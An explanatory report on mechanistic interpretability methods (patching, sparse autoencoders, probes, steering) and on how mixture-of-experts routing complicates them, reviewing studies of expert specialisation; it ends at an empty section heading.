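# How changes in AI architecture and training affect what is known about model internals

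## How model internals are studied and what the methods assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal representations and computations produce its behaviour. Researchers now mainly study large language models, which read text and predict what comes next. Engineers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, billions of numbers whose function can't simply be read from their values. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: break it into simpler parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Guessing can be hard because a network may solve a problem very differently from a person. One small network learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a method researchers understood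 only in retrospect.

Researchers developed most of their methods on dense transformers that read short passages of text. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or part of a word. Leading models have since moved away from that design in several ways. This report uses *shift* to mean a change in architecture or training, adopted by leading models, that alters something earlier studies of internals took for granted. How much a shift undermines a method depends on what the method assumes, so this section first describes the transformer itself.

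### The parts of a dense transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream*: the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer makes two additions. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, slightly simplified, the update at one position is

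hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of the attention heads and mₗ is the contribution of the feed-forward block. Unroll the equation and the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier components wrote. No layer erases the stream, though a layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, count this additivity among the main reasons why transformers lend themselves to analysis, since a researcher can ask what each component contributed. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each read. For a fixed input it acts roughly like multiplication by a constant, and researchers usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

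Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Researchers can study which positions a head copies from separately from what it copies.

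The *feed-forward* block, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position alone:

m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ maps the stream to a much larger set of hidden units, the *neurons*. The function σ is nonlinear (in the original transformer it sets negative values to zero), and W₂ writes the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the *output layer* multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix, W_U, to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. Computing the logits from the input once is called a *forward pass*. To write a sentence, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats.

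### Features and the tools that find them

Early researchers treated neurons as the natural unit of study, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things; a *monosemantic* neuron responds to one. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads have the same problem. Most researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which are the vectors computed during a forward pass. For example, if a direction φ represents "this text is in French", then projecting the activations onto φ measures how strongly the model represents that property, and adding φ to the activations should push the output towards French. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts are represented as directions, but also that others lie along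 curved surfaces or depend on nonlinear combinations.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a demonstration that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. They also cite recent work which found that the wide hidden layer of the feed-forward block, as it stands, is more interpretable than commonly thought.

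A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. It maps an activation h to a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, such that h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. Dictionaries from two training runs that differ only in random seed often share fewer than half their features. A good reconstruction also does not prove that the model itself computes with these entries.

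A *transcoder* is a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. It therefore describes the step from one vector to the next, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a single vector. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a full set can replace every feed-forward layer in the model. This takes a lot of computing because the number of parameters grows with the square of the depth. For Gemma-2-9B, Google's open nine-billion-parameter model, the full set took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips.

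A *crosscoder* is a sparse dictionary trained on two or more models or layers at once to show which features they share. Each model or layer has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same coefficients, so the models may differ in width. Crosscoders are therefore an obvious choice for comparing a model before and after further training. However, training can rotate a feature's direction without changing its meaning, and the crosscoder may then wrongly classify it as new.

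### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones using the residual stream at layer 20, the activations there contain information that distinguishes them. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

The *logit lens* converts an intermediate activation into next-token scores by applying the model's own output layer to it: logitsₗ = W_U hₗ, where hₗ is the activation at layer *l* and W_U is the output layer's weight matrix. Applied at every layer, it shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The method assumes that intermediate activations are already in the format the output layer uses, which is often untrue of the early layers.

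*Activation patching* measures the causal effect of an internal activation on the model's output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and checks how much the output changes. Path patching does the same for a single connection between two components. A researcher can use enough of these tests to map a *circuit*, a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation.

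A *steering vector* is a direction added to a model's activations to induce or suppress a behaviour: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. One common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. Steering does not change the weights and adds almost no compute. A vector that works on one set of prompts often works less well on a related set.

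### Three reference findings

Three results from 2022 are well enough understood to serve as test cases for later models.

If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position. At the second A, the induction head attends to a position whose previous token was A and copies the token there, which is B. This works for any A and B, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified these heads by showing models repeated sequences of random tokens.

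Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using context. The drop in their prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of information. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed neither change until the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads could form in a single layer. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of this in-context learning, but the researchers had only correlational evidence for their large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided causal evidence at a somewhat larger scale. Removing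 all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy at predicting synthetic token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that does this in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Induction heads, unexpectedly, also help to signal the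 repeated name.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When the researchers replaced the activity of all attention heads outside it with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the right name and the wrong one. Removing the name-mover heads reduced the margin by only 5%, because backup heads that had been nearly idle took over. By searching deliberately, the researchers also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so their account of the circuit is incomplete. All the prompts came from 15 templates. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because it requires the right name to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

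**Recall of facts in middle layers.** Meng and colleagues studied where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching in three runs. In the clean run, the model answers correctly. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model no longer answers correctly. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its clean value, then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

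Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward contributions peaked at 6.6 points and attention contributions at 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. They then edited one feed-forward matrix to change the Space Needle's location to Paris, and the model's answers changed to match.

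Causal tracing locates a fact only to within a range of layers. As *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, the method in practice restores several adjacent layers at once, five by default in that paper and ten in some examples. The paper also found surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where an edit works, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

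### What the methods take for granted

All this work relies on the same five assumptions, which were so obviously true of 2022 models that researchers seldom had reason to state them.

- **Every parameter is used on every token.** In a dense model, the clean run and the corrupted run pass through the same weights, so a change in the output traces back to the activation that the researcher swapped. In a mixture-of-experts model a patch can also change which weights run further on.
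- **There is one residual stream.** The additive equation, the logit lens and steering all need a single running vector per position, in which a component's contribution has one place to go.
- **Inputs are short text.** Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning on passages of 512 tokens, and the indirect-object prompts are single sentences. Length may affect which mechanisms form at all. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. Text also matters in a humbler way: the logit lens gives its answers in tokens, and researchers label features by reading examples.
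- **The computation of interest fits in one forward pass.** Each of the three reference findings explains the choice of a single next token, and most methods for finding circuits still do only that.
- **Attention is full.** Every position can look back at every earlier one. An induction head cannot copy a continuation that lies outside its view.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and switched on features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model therefore took two steps of reasoning within one pass, alongside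 some more direct association. But the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, so they could not explain why an attention head attended to particular positions. Even with the method's assumptions intact, they estimated that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is the standard for later work to match.

These assumptions began to fail at around the same time. Mistral AI's Mixtral, released in December 2023, had 8 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek-V3 had 256 a year later, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 DeepSeek model with more. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted inputs of up to a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, accepted text, images and sound. That September OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long *chain of thought*,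 the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with open weights, so outsiders could study the internals of such a model.

### What can survive a shift

"What researchers know about model internals" covers several things that can break independently of one another. It helps to keep four of them apart.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What it takes to survive a shift |
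|---|---|---|
| General principles | Models represent many features as directions | The same regularity appears in the new models |
| Methods | Activation patching; the recipe for training a sparse autoencoder | The procedure still runs, and its results still mean what they meant |
| Tools trained on one model | A finished dictionary of features for Gemma-2-9B | The tool works on the new model's activations without retraining |
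| Findings about one model | The 26 heads in GPT-2 small | The same mechanism turns up in the new model |

*Carry-over* is the part of earlier knowledge that still holds when it is tested on models built after a shift. Each row of the table has its own carry-over. For example, a new architecture might make every existing dictionary useless while the recipe for training dictionaries still works. A method can also fail without an obvious sign. Patching an activation in a mixture-of-experts model still returns a number, but that number may now mix two effects. A principle that nobody has tested on the new models does not yet count as carry-over, however plausible it seems.

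Some findings about model internals transfer poorly even without a shift in architecture or training. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger dense model of the same family, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the names. Dictionaries change with the random seed, and steering vectors have weaker effects on neighbouring tasks. If a circuit from GPT-2 small is missing from a 2026 mixture-of-experts model, the new architecture may not be the reason. A fair estimate of a shift's effect requires a comparison with how well the same findings transfer between two dense models.

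## Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts model splits its feed-forward layers into many small networks, called *experts*, and runs only a few of them on each token. Engineers use this design because it adds parameters without adding much computation. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several of the studies below examine, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them on each token. Attention and the residual stream are unchanged. But patching experiments relied on two runs of the same model using the same weights, and in a mixture-of-experts model they may not.

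### From router scores to output

In place of one feed-forward block, each layer has N experts, E₁ to E_N, and a *router*, a small learned function that chooses which of them process a token. In most models the router is a single matrix W_r. Given the layer's input x, it computes one score per expert:

s = W_r x

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into positive weights gᵢ. (In Qwen3 the weights of the chosen experts sum to one. Other models differ slightly.) The output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts,

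y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

which the layer adds to the residual stream just as a dense layer would. Mixtral runs 2 of its 8 experts per layer, OLMoE-1B-7B (a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI) runs 8 of 64, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Some models add *shared experts*, which run on every token.

This output is not a continuous function of x. A small change in x makes a small change in y as long as the same k experts are selected, but y jumps when one expert replaces another in the selection. The choice of experts also matters far more than their weights. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on a model with eight active experts, using perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity by 50%. Choosing eight experts at random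 raised it by 1,667%.

Training needs one more ingredient. Without intervention, a few experts tend to attract most of the tokens and improve, while the others stay undertrained. Engineers therefore usually add a *load-balancing* penalty. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

L = ‖ average over tokens of softmax(W_r x) − (1/N, …, 1/N) ‖²

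Here softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the penalty is zero when the average probability is the same for every expert. Because the average is taken over a batch of text, a few experts can still get most of the probability for a single token, as long as the batch uses all experts about equally. Some newer models balance the load without such a penalty.

### When a patch changes the route

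A toy case shows what goes wrong with activation patching. Suppose a late layer has two experts, A and B, and runs whichever scores higher. Let u be the only number in the residual stream that matters here. The router gives A a constant score of 1 and B a score of u. The outcome is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The stream contributes u to this difference. When A runs, it adds 0.5u, and when B runs, it subtracts u.

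In the original run u is 0.9. A researcher then patches an activation in an earlier layer, which raises u to 1.1.

| Run | u | Expert that runs | Logit gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | A | 1.35 | |
| Patched, routing held fixed | 1.1 | A | 1.65 | +0.30 |
| Patched, routing free | 1.1 | B | 0 | −1.35 |

An ordinary patching experiment gives only the last row. The −1.35 correctly measures the patch's effect on this model, but it combines two causes. The changed activation passing through the same weights as before contributes +0.30, and the switch to B contributes −1.65. A researcher who didn't separate these causes would conclude that the patched activation works against the right answer, even though most of the effect comes from B, a network that played no part in the original answer.

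The switch is a bigger problem for faster approximations of patching than for patching itself. Running a separate patch for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from derivatives, a technique called attribution patching. In the toy case, the derivative at u = 0.9 is 1.5, which predicts a change of +0.30. Sampling the derivative along the path from 0.9 to 1.1 gives +0.15, because the slope is 1.5 before the switch and zero after it. Neither estimate includes the drop of 1.5 at u = 1, and sampling more finely doesn't fix this.

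The same thing happens in real models. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts with inactive ones at up to three layers, at the last position of multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict the resulting change in the logit gap. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Google's Gemma 4, which runs 8 of 128. A method based on first and second derivatives at five points along the path had an average error of 0.0553 logits on Qwen. When they held the later layers' choice of experts fixed, the error fell to 0.000249, about 220 times smaller. On Gemma, it fell from 0.1215 to 0.001385. Using twenty points instead of five barely changed the Qwen error, from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on a matched set of cases.

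With the later routing fixed, the average absolute size of the interventions' effects was still 91% of its original value on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, though an individual effect can change a lot. Routing changes therefore add little to the size of a typical effect, partly because the experts near the cut-off tend to have small weights, so many swaps are between minor contributors. But routing changes account for nearly all of the error in derivative-based estimates.

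Xu and colleagues also built a correction that uses recorded router scores and expert outputs to estimate the effect of later switches. It reduced the prediction error by 60 to 63% on Qwen and by 22 to 47% on Gemma. When they used it to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of experts on Qwen, it found 79% of them, compared with 63% for the derivative method. The correction currently takes more compute than running the interventions, so it isn't yet a practical shortcut.

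A simpler fix is to run every patch twice, once with the router free to choose experts and once with the original experts fixed, and to report both results. The difference between them shows how much of the patch's effect came through changes in routing, although the fixed run has the drawback of sending inputs through experts the router would not have chosen.

### Circuits among thousands of experts

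GPT-2 small, where researchers traced the indirect-object circuit, has 12 feed-forward blocks. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts, of which 384 run on a given token. The number of sets that one layer could choose is

128! / (8! × 120!) ≈ 1.4 trillion

compared with 28 in a Mixtral layer. Over 48 layers a token has around 10⁵⁸³ conceivable routes. Nobody has to search that space, since a researcher can test components one at a time. But testing one at a time works well only if the effects roughly add up, and with experts they often don't. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each single replacement and added them to predict the effect of combinations. That recovered only 69% of the five most influential combinations on Qwen, even though each single measurement already included its own changes of route.

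Circuits are also harder to define in mixture-of-experts models. Researchers tested the indirect-object circuit by replacing the other heads' activity with its average, but an expert that did not run has no activity to average. A circuit found on one set of prompts may also include experts that never run on another set.

The influence may be more concentrated than these counts suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a preliminary look at two Qwen models, with 256 and 512 experts per layer. In a handful of attribution graphs, which map the influence of components on an output, one or two experts accounted for most of the routed influence in a layer.

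Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) give a more careful answer for factual recall in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, adapting the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the subject's name, restored one expert layer's noise-free output at the last position of the prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the true answer over a false one returned. They then restored the contribution of a single expert, keeping the routing fixed. They selected layers and experts using 128 facts and tested them on another 128.

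In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 69 in layer 44 recovered 51% of what the whole layer recovered, far more than other active experts in the same layer. The effect was specific to the fact, since a patch taken from a different fact had no useful effect. In Mixtral, the best recurring candidate did worse than the other active experts. The router's chosen pair did better than other pairs, but the effect could not be narrowed to one expert. This is odd because Mixtral activates only two experts per token, while Qwen3 activates eight. Perhaps Qwen3's 128 small experts can specialize more narrowly than Mixtral's 8 large ones, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show it.

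Lu and colleagues patched only the last position, whereas the main site in GPT-2 XL was the last token of the subject's name. Their experiment therefore does not test whether middle layers also recall facts in mixture-of-experts models, although causal tracing still works in these models once repaired.

### Are neurons inside experts easier to read?

Mixture-of-experts layers may also have made individual neurons easier to interpret. If an expert processes only certain kinds of token, its neurons may be less likely to respond to unrelated things. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on 12 models, some dense and some with experts, using 58 concepts from four groups: parts of speech, LaTeX, code and natural-language text.

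They used a *k-sparse probe*, which can use only k neurons. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between examples and non-examples, and kept the top k. They then trained a logistic regression on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They scored the probe by F1, which combines precision (how many of its positive answers are right) with recall (how many true examples it finds). A high score at k = 1 means that a single neuron is enough to track the concept. If the score becomes reasonably good only at k = 32, the model has spread the concept over many neurons.

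Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron. Dense models that used a similar number of parameters per token did much worse with one neuron but caught up as more were added. To check whether expert models did better because of their larger total size, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model of similar total size that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The expert model still had cleaner neurons. Models with sparser routing also tended to score better. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, did worst among the expert models, though still better than its dense counterparts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth, did noticeably better than Mixtral.

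However, two features of the method favour the experts. Herbst and colleagues probed each expert using only the tokens that the router had sent to it, because they wanted to measure how the expert represents what it receives. This means the router has already done part of the sorting. Using only these tokens can also create an imbalance between examples and non-examples of a concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set.

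The other advantage of expert models is that their best result is chosen from more candidates. A dense model is scored by its best layer, but an expert model is scored by its best expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 candidates, each tested on about 156 tokens on average. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 1,024 independent candidates would still look about ten points better than that by chance. Both distortions grow with sparsity. Mixtral has 256 candidates with about 310 test tokens each, while Qwen3 has 6,144 with about 80 each. So some of the trend towards cleaner neurons in sparser models could come from the procedure.

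Chance probably doesn't explain near-perfect scores on most of 58 concepts. But the size of the advantage will remain uncertain until someone runs a control by cutting dense layers into random blocks of neurons, testing each block on a small random share of the tokens, and keeping the best one.

A small experiment gives reason to doubt Herbst and colleagues' suggestion that extreme sparsity might eventually produce fully monosemantic models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a model of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 experts per layer, each so small that it reads one direction and writes one direction. They call such experts monosemantic by construction, but a single direction can still serve several unrelated purposes. When they inspected the words that each expert promotes, they judged only about 15% of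 the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared the two architectures without choosing concepts in advance. They trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer mixture-of-experts model, with the same number of active parameters, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both models. They classified 18,940 of its features (82%) as shared, 3,226 as belonging only to the dense model and 910 as belonging only to the mixture-of-experts model.

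That percentage is not robust. The researchers' first crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. They then forced a subset of features to use the same direction in both models, which required settings far from those that work for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Direction may also be the wrong test, since two models trained separately from scratch have no particular reason to give the same feature the same direction. The conclusion that the expert model has "more specialized" features fits poorly with the finding that its exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's exclusive features were active less often. Comparing two dense models with different random seeds would have shown how much of the difference is due to the experts.

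### What an expert specialises in

Developers have long disagreed about what experts do. The OLMoE and DeepSeek papers reported experts that favour particular domains, while the Mixtral paper reported no obvious pattern by topic. Later studies disagree just as much, partly because they measure different things.

Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a label for each expert. They gave it the 20 passages containing the tokens where gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the size of the expert's weighted contribution to the residual stream, was largest, and the words that the expert's output promoted according to the logit lens. To test the label, they had another language model classify 20 passages by whether they fitted it. The expert was highly active in 10 of these, and other experts were in the other 10. Across 14 layers of three models, most experts scored above 0.8. The labels tend to describe narrow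 tasks. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes chemical suffixes, and a Qwen3 expert deals with the administrative geography of Iran.

They then checked whether the labels predict what experts do in new text. They generated 20 test sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ranked the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's logit. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time.

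These figures are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert and that its contribution was positive. An expert picked at random would be absent from 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is about what chance would give. The better evidence is the contrast with sentences written for the expert, where it was consistently present. The test also measures only attribution, since nobody switched the experts off to see what changed.

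In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and recorded the average routing weight of each expert in each domain. In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same two to five experts in a layer ranked near the top in almost every domain. In one layer, four of these experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. The researchers call such a group a "standing committee" and think it handles syntax and the framing of questions, leaving specialist knowledge to the other experts.

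By default, though, the researchers recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt. Exam questions in law and in chemistry often end in the same format, so similar routing may reflect the format rather than the subject. A load-balanced model can still have a committee at the last token because that token is a tiny part of any batch. Blocking the committee in any one of the layers they highlight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not compare this with blocking other experts of similar weight. Models cope badly with random experts, so removing any heavily used group might do similar harm.

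Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation that covers both findings. The router is a matrix, so tokens with similar inputs must get similar scores:

‖W_r x − W_r x′‖ ≤ ‖W_r‖ ‖x − x′‖

They prove a tighter version, which considers only the directions in which the inputs vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models. On this view, experts specialise because the residual stream already groups similar tokens together, and a committee appears wherever inputs from different domains share a large component. Very different inputs can also end up with the same experts, so sharing experts doesn't show that inputs are similar. If every input is a shared vector μ plus an individual part, the load-balancing penalty pushes W_r μ towards a vector with equal entries. Adding the same number to every expert's score doesn't change which experts are chosen, so the router learns to ignore what the tokens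 have in common. The researchers saw signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but not in a model trained without the penalty. The second model was also trained with a different optimiser, which could explain the difference.

They conclude that explaining specialisation is at least as hard as explaining the geometry of the residual stream. That sounds discouraging, but it also means that methods for the residual stream apply to the router. Each row of W_r is a direction, and in effect a probe that the model itself uses. If a sparse autoencoder describes the input as x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ, then the score of expert i, with wᵢ its row of W_r, is approximately

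sᵢ ≈ Σ zⱼ (wᵢ · dⱼ)

so a researcher can ask which features push a token towards which expert.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b has a single domain. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predict its selection. They then had a language model describe each feature and grouped the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if the expert had a single domain, and into 16.6 on average if the features were a random assortment. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert responded both to C preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

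Lasy and colleagues describe this as superposition at the level of experts, and give two reasons to expect it. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing also works against single-domain experts when batches are small, because even a batch that is mostly about medicine has to be spread across all the experts. Their standard for a single domain is strict, though, because a broad subject such as programming could easily fill several of the 50 clusters that cover the corpus. An average of 11 clusters per expert rules out one narrow topic per expert, but does less to rule out experts that each handle a broad field with a few exceptions.

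They also wrote descriptions of each expert from its most predictive features, and tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to tell when the router selects the expert. On gpt-oss-20b the descriptions scored 0.49, against 0.30 for a list of the tokens that most often go to each expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.26, only slightly below the token lists. The feature-based descriptions were still far from complete. With a slightly different autoencoder on gpt-oss-20b, 53% of the positive predictions were wrong.

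### Strongest activations or every routing decision

Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 and describe experts that specialize in clearly defined tasks, while Lasy and colleagues report scores around 0.5 and describe experts that each do many unrelated jobs. An obvious explanation is that the first study looked at the moments when an expert contributes most, whereas the second looked at everything the router sends it.

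Lasy and colleagues ran a version of the Herbst procedure under their own test. It scored 0.305 on OLMoE, which both groups studied, and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b. Their test also used 15 positive passages for every 85 negatives, which is closer to how often an expert actually runs, while Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers. This change alone lowers F1. A description that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of passage scores 0.80 on a balanced test and 0.55 on a 15-to-85 test. So about half of the fall on OLMoE could come from the change in proportions. The rest must come from testing all routing decisions, a stricter scoring prompt, or both.

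Better evidence comes from a study that separates an expert's selection from its contribution. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, and the encoder is linear apart from a bias and a final threshold, each active feature splits exactly into contributions from the experts that ran:

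activation of feature j = Σ gᵢ (eⱼ · Eᵢ(x)) + bias

where eⱼ is the encoder's direction for that feature. The researchers averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens, so they did not restrict themselves to an expert's strongest moments.

In layer 30, the top-weighted expert received 23% of the routing weight on average, and the eighth received 7%. Their contributions to features were much more uneven, with the largest contributor supplying 51% of a feature's activation and the smallest only 0.5%. In each layer, between 85% and 93% of features had one or two dominant experts. The features that each expert dominated fell into recognisable subfields. For one expert, 87% of a sample of these features concerned Java development, compared with 2% for the other experts in the layer. Another expert covered geometry, and another front-end web code. However, a list of the tokens routed to an expert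 contained mostly words such as "the" and "of".

This suggests that the difference between contribution and selection matters more than the difference between strong and weak activations. The router has to select eight experts for every token, and some of them add almost nothing to a given feature. A description of all the tokens routed to an expert also has to account for those to which it contributes little. Results from Herbst and colleagues are consistent with this. They measured how far OLMoE's experts differ from the layer average in the tokens they receive and in the tokens they promote, and found that specialisation in promoted tokens rose sharply in late layers.

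Some of the conflict remains. Zhuo and colleagues count features, so one that is active once in a million tokens counts as much as one that responds to every comma. Java may therefore make up only a small share of the tokens an expert processes, even if 87% of its features are for Java. Some of the experts they studied are also still mixed, such as one that handles both algorithms and physical exercise. The models differ too, with 128 experts per layer in Qwen3 and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each expert in gpt-oss-20b may have more to cover. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same experts.

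In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that individual neurons can specialise in a domain even when the expert containing them handles several. In six models, they ranked neurons by the size of their weighted contributions on text from different domains and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Within experts, samples from the same domain shared far more neurons than their overlap in experts would predict. For each domain, some experts held an unusually large share of the neurons exclusive to it, and the router tended to favour those experts for that domain. But the same experts also held neurons for other domains.

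An expert, then, seems to be a mixed group of neurons with a bias towards certain kinds of work, which is also why experts with a preference are easy to find. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56% of the experts in a Qwen base model favoured either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in Nvidia's Nemotron. We can infer little about what else an expert does from its preference for Hebrew.

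### Which methods still work

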